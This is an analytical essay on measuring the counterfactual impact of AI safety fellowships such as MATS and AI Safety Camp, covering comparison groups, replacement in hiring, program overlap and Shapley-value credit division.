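A lottery can feel unfair, since the best applicant might lose. Fodor and Tidmarsh suggest a milder version for conferences, in which organizers admit a random half of about 60 borderline applicants. The strongest applicants would still be admitted outright. But a single trial with 30 people per group would detect a difference between 60% and 45% only about a fifth of the time, so organizers would have to repeat it and pool the results. In the discussion of the audit, one commenter argued that a lottery is fair if the ranking is mostly noise and the organizers explain the rules beforehand. Applicants who lose could receive a certificate saying that they had qualified, which would give them some of the credential that fellows get.

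### Objections to comparison groups

Kidd's main objection to randomizing is that mentors, not MATS staff, decide whom to take. The best mentors want to work only with the best people, and a program that assigned them fellows by lottery might lose them. This is a serious argument against drawing names from the whole applicant pool, but a mentor with one place could name two acceptable candidates and have one picked at random. Mentors who refused could stay out of the trial. Looking up past applicants who narrowly missed a place requires nothing from mentors, though it works best if the mentors' rankings still exist, because a mentor may have chosen someone for a reason that the application score doesn't capture.

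Kidd also thinks there is too little time. He considers every cohort important and notes that a fellowship's best results take 6 to 18 months to appear. Thomas-Walters replied that urgency favors the retrospective design, since it doesn't change any admission decisions. She is right. The alumni of 2022 to 2024 and the applicants MATS rejected in those years have had plenty of time to find jobs. Urgency is a stronger objection to a new trial, whose results might arrive two or three cohorts later.

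Another objection is that studies of applicants near the admission threshold leave out the strongest participants. The person who had worked with ML4Good said that it runs each bootcamp mostly for the three best participants, who often achieve more than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters replied that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so a program may make the most difference for applicants near the threshold.

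Even if her reply is correct about entry rates, it may be wrong about value. Suppose a star's career is worth 20 ordinary ones, and a program raises the star's chance of entering the field by only two percentage points. That is worth 0.4 of an ordinary career, compared with 0.15 for raising a borderline applicant's chance by 15 points. The threshold estimate is right for deciding whether to expand a cohort from 100 to 120, because the extra 20 people will come from just below the line, but it can't determine whether the program should exist. For that, an evaluator would need a lottery that included the top applicants, or a model like the one in the replication of the grant study, which extends the estimate to all applicants but relies on assumptions about quality that nobody can observe directly.

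Finally, rejected applicants may join another program. Four of the 14 who answered Impact Academy's survey had done something similar to Future Academy. Suppose 30% of an AI safety program's near-misses attend an equally good fellowship elsewhere, and either fellowship raises their chance of entering the field from 45% to 60%. The near-misses' entry rate will then be 49.5%, and the measured effect will shrink from 15 points to 10.5. Detecting the smaller effect takes about 350 people per group, twice as many as detecting a 15-point effect.

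Comparing participants with applicants who narrowly missed selection gives a smaller estimate of a fellowship's effect if some of those applicants trained elsewhere. A donor deciding whether to keep one fellowship open may want this estimate, because some of its applicants would go to other programs if it closed. A funder that pays for the whole set of fellowships should not use it, because it counts no benefit from training people whom another program would have trained. Evaluators should therefore record what the near-misses did next, so that readers can calculate both this estimate and the larger one that assumes no other fellowship was available.

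## Would someone else have filled the job?

Suppose a fellowship persuades a physicist to enter AI safety, and a safety organization then hires her. If the organization would otherwise have hired someone almost as good, the fellowship adds little to the work that gets done. Replacement is the extent to which an alumnus's job would otherwise have gone to someone about as good. It can cancel most of a program's effect even if none of its alumni would have entered the field without it, because the field gains only if the job would have stayed empty or gone to someone weaker.

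A comment on *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* applies this question to support jobs. Research assistants sometimes justify their work by the time they save a great researcher. But if another assistant would have done the job equally well, the researcher would have saved that time anyway.

### Adding replacement to the formula

To account for replacement, multiply the number of additional researchers by k, the share of each job's value that the field would have lost without the alumnus:

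cost per researcher's worth of added work = C ÷ (N × (p₁ − p₀) × k)

k = e + (1 − e) × g

Here e is the chance that the job would have stayed empty, and g is how much less good the runner-up would have done, as a fraction of the good the alumnus does. If the runner-up would have done 90% as much good, g is 0.1.

The invented program added ten researchers for $1 million, or $100,000 each. With replacement, the cost depends on the jobs those ten took:

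| Jobs that would have stayed empty | Lead over the runner-up | Researchers' worth of work added | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 10% | 8.2 | $122,000 |
| 5 of 10 | 10% | 5.5 | $182,000 |
| 2 of 10 | 33% | 4.7 | $214,000 |
| 2 of 10 | 10% | 2.8 | $357,000 |
| None | 10% | 1.0 | $1,000,000 |

The formula assumes that the runner-up does nothing useful instead, which is often wrong. *Altruistic organizations should consider counterfactuals* points out that many candidates for such jobs would also do a lot of good somewhere else. A runner-up who loses one safety job may get another and displace a third person. The chain ends when someone takes a job that would have stayed empty or leaves the field. If the job would have stayed empty, the field has gained a whole researcher, even though the alumnus's own employer had another good candidate. But some people do leave the field. A commenter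 on *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* says that when 300 to 500 people apply for each job, employers pass over many similarly capable candidates, some of whom eventually give up and find other work.

### Who is scarce in 2026

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* draws on five interviews with senior operations staff and every relevant post and document Żurek could find from about the past three years. She concluded that training programs supply plenty of young technical researchers, but that the field is short of research managers, experienced operations staff, grantmakers, and senior researchers to mentor the young ones.

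Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, but that doesn't prove there are more good applicants than places. People apply to several programs, and someone with a 3% chance at each of five has about a 14% chance of getting into at least one, if the decisions are independent. Żurek also found that many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for, presumably because the selectors don't think the remaining applicants are good enough.

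The number of graduates is better evidence. If 80% of the 2,000 to 2,500 fellows expected in 2026 found work in the field, the share Kidd reports for older MATS alumni, they would need 1,600 to 2,000 jobs. Nobody seems to know whether that many exist. The latest good estimate of the field's size that Żurek could find is from 2023.

MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. John Teichman, who conducted all the interviews, calls the report a synthesis of impressions and "not a quantitative study". The interviews covered mostly technical work and some governance. He found that a senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of mentoring suffers. Even organizations with money to hire therefore look for people who can work independently from the start.

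The two sources agree, but they aren't independent, because Żurek relies on Teichman's interviews for this point. Żurek also warns that much of her review comes from Kidd and MATS, and she had been in the field for only four months. But MATS has little reason to exaggerate a surplus of the people it trains, which makes the finding more believable. It has more reason to stress that employers rely on fellowships to find staff, which Teichman also reports.

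Employers' behavior is harder to interpret. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people on the hiring side. One organization received 670 applications for a single job, yet interviewees described jobs that stayed open for months. Some said employers would rather leave a job empty than risk hiring the wrong person. The interviewers found most of the professionals through an earlier article about hiring problems, so the sample probably overrepresents frustrated applicants.

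The two possible explanations have opposite implications for training. If none of the 670 can do the job, a program that produces someone who can fills an empty post, and k is close to 1. If several of them can do it but the employer is too cautious or can't tell which, one more good applicant changes very little. The interviews support both explanations. One hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 people per round who looked ready to advance, while another organization found that candidates with impressive résumés did surprisingly badly in work trials.

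### What each shortage means for one more trainee

If a shortage of junior talent limits the field, almost every additional researcher fills a job that would otherwise stay empty, and the original $100,000 figure is about right. Some specialties may have such a shortage. Żurek cites an analysis in which nearly half of the jobs at AI labs on one major job board required information security skills, and she found very few programs that teach them.

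If a shortage of mentors limits the field, one more junior who needs supervision adds little, because their mentor could have supervised someone else. The trainee's value then depends on how soon they can work alone and mentor others. Teichman's interviewees expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years as AI takes over more routine work, so a slow learner might not be able to work alone until the entry-level jobs had gone. A program that trained research managers would do better if mentors are scarce, and Żurek notes that a good research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher.

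Holton and Yagudin argued that if money is the limit, it matters who pays the researcher after training. Suppose training an additional researcher costs $100,000 and the person then works for five years at $80,000 a year, the salary Holton and Yagudin used. If someone outside the field pays the salary, the original funder spends $20,000 per year of research. If the same funder pays it, the total is $500,000, or $100,000 per year of research, which is more than the $80,000 a year needed to pay an existing researcher. They argued that producing more researchers would not advance a field that can't afford to employ them. They noted that many research questions had nobody funded to work on them, but couldn't tell whether the field lacked researchers or money.

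This calculation leaves out a drawback of outside money, which is that companies and governments often have a fixed number of positions. Teichman found that limits on headcount stopped some large organizations from growing even when they clearly had the capacity to. If a company is going to hire exactly ten safety researchers, an alumnus who gets one of those jobs displaces another candidate, so most of the research that the philanthropist gets for free would have happened anyway.

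Finally, organizations may be unable to hire and manage more people, or grantmakers unable to assess more proposals. Żurek cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 grantmakers work on AI safety worldwide, and that they leave promising opportunities unfunded for lack of time. Under either constraint, one more trainee mostly adds to the number of people waiting for a job or a grant, and an experienced head of operations or a grantmaker would be worth far more.

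Each of these limits probably applies in some part of the field. A program whose alumni go into information security could have a k near 1, while one that trains junior interpretability researchers could have a k near 0.2, so a single figure for the whole field would mislead a funder choosing between them.

### Benefits that don't depend on an empty post

A program can still help when every job would have been filled, for example by screening candidates. Teichman found that employers trust direct experience of working with someone, or a recommendation from a colleague they know, more than credentials, interviews or publications. A fellowship gives a mentor months to observe a candidate. Suppose this made employers' choices 10% better across the invented program's 40 placements. That would add four researchers' worth of work, at $250,000 each, even if all 40 people would have entered the field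 anyway. Part of the apparent selection effect in the alumni data would then be a service to employers.

Saving employers time is worth much less than helping them choose better. According to *New talent is coming to AI safety*, employers spend between 30 seconds and about five minutes on each application. Even at five minutes each, reading 670 applications takes about 56 hours, and that time costs far less than the $40,800 MATS spends on one more fellow.

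If screening is the main benefit, a full fellowship may also be an expensive way to provide it. Some of the employers MATS Research interviewed suggested four-week work trials, which could assess four to five times as many people but would produce less research. Others thought even three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision.

Screening can also do harm if employers treat a fellowship as a requirement and reject good candidates who lack one. Five interviewees involved in hiring in *New talent is coming to AI safety* described questions about candidates' values that in practice favored people who had attended the right events and programs.

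Programs may also speed up hiring. If each of the 40 placements happened three months sooner because the employer already trusted the candidate, the field would gain ten years of work for $1 million. But this requires employers to shorten their hiring process for alumni. One professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, and a mentor's reference would save little time if the employer still insisted on every stage.

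The replacement argument is weakest for founders and research leads, because they create jobs. In the table row where two of the ten jobs would have stayed empty and the alumni's lead was 10%, the program adds 2.8 researchers' worth of work at $357,000 each. If one of the ten alumni instead starts a team and hires four people who would otherwise have left the field, the program adds about 7.5 at $133,000 each. The more good juniors the field is turning away, the easier it is to find those four. The team still needs money, though, and Żurek found no solid evidence that the field has too few founders.

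### Asking employers

Employers can say who else applied for a job, but alumni usually can't. The closest thing to a precedent comes from 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit whose headhunting service sends employers lists of promising candidates. 80,000 Hours (2025) counted 15 cases that year in which a search led someone to take a job that otherwise probably wouldn't have been filled. In each case, the employer had not been considering the candidate, and the candidate had not applied by any other route.

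This is good evidence that the employer would not have hired that person without the search. It is weaker evidence that the job would have stayed empty, because the employer may have had other acceptable candidates. De Santis reported in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles* (August 2026) that about half of the people hired for the jobs 80,000 Hours searches for were never in its database of over 16,000 candidates, so employers evidently find many suitable people elsewhere.

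The headhunting record also shows roughly how much staff time it takes to match people to jobs without training them. Between 2023 and mid-2025, 80,000 Hours ran 491 searches and learned of 24 placements that they had helped bring about, or about one for every 20 searches. A search used to take two to five hours of staff time, so each placement took about 40 to 100 hours, and less once software did most of the work. If the field already has enough trained people, headhunting is a much cheaper way to fill jobs than a fellowship.

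80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* describes a survey of 91 organizations about its job board. Among the 45 that gave usable answers, applicants from the board made up about 21% of the top candidates. But that figure doesn't show how good the other 79% were, which we would need to know to estimate how well they could have replaced the board's applicants.

An older survey came closer to asking about value but used the wrong comparison for judging replacement. In 2018, employers said how much money would make them indifferent to a recent hire stopping work, for them or anyone else, for three years. 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much* explains that a new employee's added value should be measured against making no hire, after subtracting salary and the cost of management time. That subtraction matters a great deal if managers are scarce. To account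 for replacement, though, the hire should usually be compared with the employer's second choice.

Data on how long jobs stay vacant would also help, especially if junior jobs fill in weeks and senior ones take months. A long vacancy could mean either that nobody suitable applied or that the employer was slow, so employers would also need to record how many candidates they judged good enough to hire and whether they had to advertise again.

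The most useful question would be what the employer would have done if the person it hired had not applied. Suppose a survey covered 50 alumni in jobs lasting two years, with these answers:

| Without this candidate | Jobs | Work added, in full-length jobs |
|---|---|---|
| The job would have stayed empty | 10 | 10 |
| The runner-up, who is 15% less valuable, would have got it | 30 | 4.5 |
| Someone equally good would have filled it four months later | 10 | 1.7 |

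The total is 16.2 out of 50, so k is about 0.32, and the hypothetical program's cost per additional researcher rises from $100,000 to about $310,000. Employers may exaggerate how much better their choice was, so they should record scores for the finalists before making an offer. Evaluators should check where the runners-up were working a year later, because a runner-up who found another safety job may have filled a post that would otherwise have stayed empty.

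## When several programs claim the same alumni

Even if employers could say exactly what they would have lost without an alumnus, funders would still not know which program to credit. Someone who takes a BlueDot course, joins AI Safety Camp and then spends a summer at MATS appears in the results of all three. Each program counts the whole success but only its own costs, so each can look cheap even when their combined cost for that researcher is high.

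### How much the programs overlap

Christopher Clay checked the profiles of 647 current and former fellows of nine programs by hand and found that 139 of them, or 21.5%, had done at least one other fellowship. He chose "late-stage" fellowships, meaning ones he believed could lead straight to a job. Thomas-Walters, in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, calls this the largest alumni dataset in the field and dates it to January 2024. It is probably newer, because a comment on it cites the count of 446 alumni that MATS gave in 2025.

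| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another | Did one before | Did one after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 20.6% | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI (AI governance) | 118 | 20.3% | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA (Cambridge) | 84 | 29.8% | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 25.4% | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos (European policy) | 62 | 32.3% | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| All nine | 647 | 21.5% | 12.4% | 11.1% |

ERA looks like a feeder for other programs, since its fellows were twice as likely to do another fellowship afterwards as to have done one before. MATS fellows were more likely to have done another fellowship before than after.

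Of the 647 people, 80 had done another fellowship before the one Clay studied, and 72 did one afterward. If every program counted all of its own alumni, these people would appear at least 799 times, and adding up the programs' totals would overstate the number of people by roughly 23%. This error is small compared with the uncertainty about how many of them would have entered the field anyway, which can change the cost per researcher by a factor of five.

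The true overlap is probably larger. Clay could only find people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, who he estimates are a third to a half of all alumni. He also thinks people tend to leave less competitive programs off their profiles, and his list of nine fellowships excludes introductory courses, which many fellows take first. His counts are also rough. He lists nine direct moves between GovAI and IAPS, a think tank with its own fellowship, but his table shows only four of the 12 IAPS alumni doing any other fellowship.

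Clay doubted that it was efficient for over 10% of fellows to do another fellowship afterwards. Commenters disagreed, and one argued that a fellowship provides about three months of funding and mentorship, while some people need six months. A cost estimate doesn't depend on who is right, as long as each person's total includes the cost of the second fellowship.

### Two programs and one organization

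Both AI Safety Camp and MATS count Apollo Research, which studies and tests frontier AI models, among their successes. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, is the MATS alumnus who says Apollo would not exist without MATS. *Funding case AI Safety Camp 11* lists two founders of Apollo and four other Apollo jobs among the positions of camp alumni. In the comments on *Funding case AI Safety Camp*, Lucius Bushnaq wrote that his camp project still influences Apollo's research and that he knows of no other formal program that could have brought him into the field.

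Apollo Research's first donors and its sponsor could claim a share too. Apollo launched with donor funding as a sponsored project of the research organization Rethink Priorities, which gave it charitable status. It has since left Rethink Priorities to become a public benefit corporation, as Apollo Research (2026) announced in January. If Apollo needed the camp, MATS, its first donors and its sponsor, all four could truthfully say that Apollo would not exist without them, and so could its founders.

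Hobbhahn's statement is stronger evidence than the camp's list, because it is about what would have happened without MATS, while the list only shows where the camp's alumni went. Hobbhahn attended both programs, so an evaluator could ask him whether he would have reached MATS without the camp, but nobody seems to have published an answer.

Apollo also shows why a small overlap can matter a lot. Clay found only nine direct moves between the camp and MATS, and even if he missed more than half of them, the total would be a small share of the several hundred people who have attended each program. But if the people who did both include the founders of an organization like Apollo, they could account for much of the value that either program claims.

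### Why true claims can add up to too much

*The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* uses a donor called Victoria to illustrate the problem. She hears about effective giving from one organization, finds a good charity through another, and gives it $1 million. If any one of the three had been missing, the charity would have received nothing. Victoria and the two organizations can therefore each claim an impact of $1 million, for a total of $3 million, although the charity received only $1 million.

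None of the three claims is wrong, but adding them up is a mistake because each compares the actual world with a different alternative. Victoria's claim compares it with a world without Victoria, in which both organizations still exist. The combined impact of all three is the difference between the actual world and one without any of them.

The post also warns against assuming that everyone else would have done the same things without MATS. If MATS closed, some of its mentors and applicants would go to other programs, so its impact is smaller than that assumption implies.

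The opposite error occurs when programs can replace each other. Suppose two bootcamps would each turn 60% of a group into researchers, and attending both is no better than attending one. If either bootcamp closed, the other would still produce the same researchers, so each one's counterfactual impact is zero. A funder who closed both for that reason would lose all of those researchers.

For two programs, the error from adding up their claims is:

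sum of claims − true total = v(AB) − v(A) − v(B)

The sum of the programs' claims minus their true total is v(AB) − v(A) − v(B), where v(A) is the share of people who become researchers because of program A alone, v(B) is the share for B alone, and v(AB) is the share for both. If the programs help each other, this difference is positive, so the claims add up to more than the true total. For the two bootcamps, it is 60 − 60 − 60 = −60 percentage points, because the claims add up to zero and the true total is 60%.

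### A worked example

Suppose program A is a camp that costs $3,000 per person, and program B is a fellowship that costs $40,000 per person. Nobody in a group of participants would enter the field without help. 10% would enter after attending only A, 30% after only B, and 60% after both.

If A is already running, adding B raises the share from 10% to 60%, so B can claim 50 percentage points. If B is already running, adding A raises it from 30% to 60%, so A can claim 30. The two claims add up to 80 points, 20 more than the 60% share with both programs running.

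The Shapley value avoids this by averaging over the orders in which the programs could have joined. A adds 10 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, and B adds 30 or 50:

A's share = ½ × 10% + ½ × 30% = 20%

B's share = ½ × 30% + ½ × 50% = 40%

The shares now add up to 60%. The EA Forum wiki's *Shapley values* entry lists this among the rule's advantages, along with giving equal contributors equal credit and ignoring who came first.

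| Rule | A's share | A's cost per researcher | B's share | B's cost per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each program alone | 10% | $30,000 | 30% | $133,000 |
| Each added to the other | 30% | $10,000 | 50% | $80,000 |
| Shapley value | 20% | $15,000 | 40% | $100,000 |

Together the programs cost $43,000 per person, and 60% of participants become researchers, so the combined cost is about $72,000 per researcher. Neither program's own cost per researcher matches that figure under any of the three rules. For 100 people, the programs spend $4.3 million and produce 60 researchers. Adding their separate claims of 30 and 50 would give 80 researchers at about $54,000 each.

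A's cost per researcher varies threefold between the rules, although nothing about the program changes. Programs therefore have to use the same rule to compare their costs. For example, the Arb estimate for AI Safety Camp gives the camp full credit for every conversion, so it isn't comparable with a Shapley figure for another program.

The example also assumes that we know the three conversion rates. In practice, people who attend both programs are not a random sample. If B admits only the most promising of A's graduates, those who attended both will do very well even if B adds nothing. A's and B's alumni records would show the same 60%, and the programs would seem to help each other even though B had only selected strong candidates.

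### The dispute over dividing credit

People on the EA Forum have argued about this for years, mostly using charities as examples. In *Triple counting impact in EA*, Joey (2018) imagined four organizations that each spend $500 to reach the same donor, who then gives $1,000. Each reports raising $2 for every $1 it spent, but together they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000. Joey, who worked at one of the four, Charity Science, argued that the same happens with people, since a new charity's founders, advisers and early donors could each claim all of its impact. He wanted organizations to publish their methods, agree on common ones and accept independent evaluation.

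Someone at 80,000 Hours said in the replies that such extreme cases were fairly uncommon. Without the advisers, the founders might have found similar help or started something else worthwhile. 80,000 Hours rarely claimed more than 30% of the impact of a career change, and usually assumed it had only brought the change forward by six months to four years. This is a sensible precaution, but four organizations that each claimed 30% of the same career change would still claim 120% together.

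Another commenter thought the idea of credit was misleading. His organization had asked campaign groups how much credit they deserved for a policy change, and they gave answers like "40%", which he couldn't interpret. It worked better to ask them when the change would have happened if they had done nothing.

Sempere (2019) argued in *Shapley values* for dividing credit because counterfactual claims can lead people to make bad choices together. In one example, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project that produces 15 units of good, or each fund a separate project that produces 10. If each counts their own counterfactual impact, the joint project seems better because each can claim all 15 units, even though the separate projects produce 20 in total. Under the Shapley rule, each gets credit for 7.5 units from the joint project or 10 from a separate one, so they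 choose the separate projects.

One reply changed the example so that Bob has already given his $1,000 to the joint project. Alice can then add 15 units by completing it or 10 by funding something else. Under a simple Shapley calculation, she should still choose the 10. Defenders of the rule answered that she should treat Bob's payment as settled. Only her decision then remains, so her Shapley value equals her counterfactual impact and she should complete the project. Another commenter objected that funders' choices are seldom settled, because funders watch each other and adjust their grants the following year.

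The right approach for AI safety programs depends on the donor. Coefficient Giving supplies nearly all of MATS's donations and has given Kairos $50 million, so it can choose between combinations of programs directly, without dividing the credit among them. A small donor to AI Safety Camp has no influence on whether MATS runs next year and can treat that as given.

The Shapley rule is hard to apply even for dividing credit after the fact, because evaluators need a conversion rate for every possible combination of programs. Two programs have four combinations, including neither, while nine fellowships have 512.

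The shares also depend on what counts as one contributor. In Sempere's example, a nonprofit that reminds people to get vaccinated by the government has a cost per vaccination of $0.40 if the government counts as one contributor and $2.20 if it counts as ten agencies. The worked example also changes if B is really two organizations, one that finds mentors and one that pays stipends, and neither can achieve anything alone. A's share then falls from 20% to about 17%, and its cost per researcher rises from $15,000 to $18,000. Kairos runs a network of student groups, a series of workshops, and SPAR, so counting it as three contributors instead of one would change the results of every program that shares its alumni.

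Employers can also claim a share of the credit. Suppose seven equally good candidates, who would otherwise be idle, apply for one job. No single candidate makes a difference, because another would take the job. The Shapley rule gives the employer 87.5% of the credit and each candidate about 1.8%. (Sempere's published figures of 85.7% and 2.4% are correct for six candidates.) If alumni face similar competition, most of the credit goes to whoever created the job, which leaves little for the programs that trained the candidates.

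### Deciding what to fund next

A fair division of past credit can be a bad guide to the next grant. In the worked example, suppose a third program could produce additional researchers at $90,000 each. B's Shapley cost is $100,000 per researcher, so the third program looks better. But if the funder closes B and moves its $4 million, the third program produces 44 researchers and A, now on its own, produces ten, for a total of 54. A and B together produce 60. The funder should have compared the $90,000 with $80,000, which is the cost of each researcher B adds when A is already running.

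The Shapley figure can also overstate a program's cost-effectiveness. Suppose the alternative costs $20,000 per researcher. A's Shapley figure of $15,000 is lower, but B isn't worth funding compared with that alternative, and without B, A costs $30,000 per researcher.

For this group of people, a funder who can get researchers elsewhere for less than $30,000 each should fund neither program. Between $30,000 and $80,000 it should fund only A, and above $80,000 it should fund both. None of these decisions uses a Shapley value. Sempere argues informally that people who each maximize their Shapley value per dollar will also maximize the total. That can work if the calculation includes every other use of the money, but then someone must already have compared the combinations and found the best one.

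Counterfactual claims can mislead donors when several funders rely on each other. The commenter from 80,000 Hours described two organizations that each spend $6 and together raise $10 that neither could raise alone. A donor who is sure that one will spend its $6 can give $6 to the other and raise $10. If neither will spend its $6 without the other, the donor is deciding whether to spend $12 to raise $10, and should keep the money. A large donor who could fund both should also compare their total spending with the total raised. The commenter suggested that the EA Funds, which make grants to many such organizations, might evaluate them as a portfolio.

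Funders also need to ask whether a program's marginal claim would hold if the program grew. A's figure of $10,000 assumes that everyone who attends A also attends B. If A doubles to 200 people and B has only 100 places, the other 100 can't attend B, and only 10% of them become researchers, at a cost of $30,000 per researcher. The cheapest program on the list can therefore be a poor use of additional money if the next program has no room for its graduates.

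If A could find many more people as promising as its current participants, expanding A might be better than funding B. The $4 million spent on B would pay for about 1,330 more places at A, which would produce 133 researchers at the 10% rate, while B adds only 50. The choice depends on whether the field has more suitable people than A has places, which we can't determine from either program's share of past credit.

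### Stages of a pipeline

In a comment on Holton and Yagudin's assessment, Kidd pointed out that some alumni of AI Safety Camp and other programs later attend MATS, and that each program's Shapley value is often hard to work out. Rather than divide credit, he proposed judging each program by how well it does the job of its stage in the talent pipeline, including its cost, the time it saves participants and the mentor time it uses. Funders would then give more to whichever stage was most restricting the flow of people to later ones, taking into account how much difference money could make there.

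Kidd put both MATS and the camp at the stage that turns "informed talent" (people who understand the problem) into "empowered talent" (people who can develop solutions and get funded or hired). He thinks the stage before it, which makes people aware of the problem, is generally much cheaper.

Linda Linsefors, one of the camp's organizers, rejected this framework. She said she couldn't place the camp at any stage because its participants are at very different points in their careers. Some attend more than once, and someone who had led a project the year before was now contributing expertise to another as an ordinary participant. She also thought pipeline diagrams make the camp and MATS look like better and worse versions of the same thing, when they use different resources to help different people. She had no alternative diagram, and suspected that any equally tidy one would be just as bad.

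Holton mostly agreed with Kidd and saw MATS as a next step for many of the camp's participants. Individual careers give some support to both views. One alumnus commented on the assessment that he had left his job and spent four months on a camp project while taking an introductory AI safety course. He then attended MATS and its follow-on program and became an independent researcher. His move from the camp to MATS fits Kidd's model, but he started research before finishing the introductory course. Another person attended MATS first and was working on a camp project when they answered the MATS alumni survey.

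Clay found 33 MATS fellows who had done another fellowship before MATS and 15 who did one after. Fellows therefore tended to do MATS later, but it was not the last stage of a strict pipeline. Even AI Safety Camp, which also calls itself an incubator for new organizations, describes itself as partly a "talent funnel" in its appeal on the funding platform Manifund, so its organizers evidently find the idea useful for some purposes.

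Kidd's proposal is more useful to a funder because it is meant to find where more money would help. But Linsefors's objection shows that stage should be assigned to each participant rather than to each program. If programs recorded how far along each person was on arrival, a funder could compare what the camp and MATS do for people who start from the same point. The camp could then get credit for helping an experienced engineer change fields as well as for helping a student try research for the first time.

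### What a shared database could fix

Kidd has suggested assembling a database of everyone who works in AI safety and tracing how they got there. Kairos is already piloting a similar database, Talent Commons, with several organizations in the US. It is mainly meant to help employers and programs find promising people, but Kairos also hopes to use it to track the impact of field-building programs. People will be able to see everything in their own profiles, add to it or opt out. *Contract Software Engineer*, Kairos' advertisement for a developer, lists MATS, BlueDot, 80,000 Hours and Horizon, which runs a policy fellowship, among the intended partners.

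With shared records, evaluators could count each person once, however many programs they attended. They could see the order of the programs and add up what all of them spent on the same person, which no program can do alone. They could also apply one definition of working in AI safety to everybody. Clay judged partly by eye who was working in AI safety and arrived at about 80% of alumni. He separately estimated that about 30 of the fellows, or 4.5%, worked at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams, and funders may disagree about how to count those people.

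Even with a shared database, evaluators would still need comparison groups to estimate how programs affected people's careers. Records of rejected applicants could help provide those groups.

The number of people who attended any particular combination of programs would also be small. If Clay's nine moves between AI Safety Camp and MATS were made by nine different people, and six of them worked in the field, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of working in the field would run from about 30% to 93%. Even with several times as many people, an evaluator could not reliably tell whether the two programs make each other more effective or just attract the same kind of person.

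Letting people opt out is right, since the records contain sensitive career information, but it can bias the results. Suppose 75% of all alumni work in AI safety and 10% of all alumni opt out, all of whom have left the field. The placement rate in the database would then be 83%. Publishing the number of opt-outs from each program would at least let readers calculate the possible error.

Kairos also runs several of the programs that the database would be used to evaluate. It has a good reason to build the database, but other people should do the evaluation. Clay gives access to his dataset person by person because it contains personal information, and he asks people outside the major AI safety organizations to explain why they want it. Kairos could give independent researchers access in the same way.
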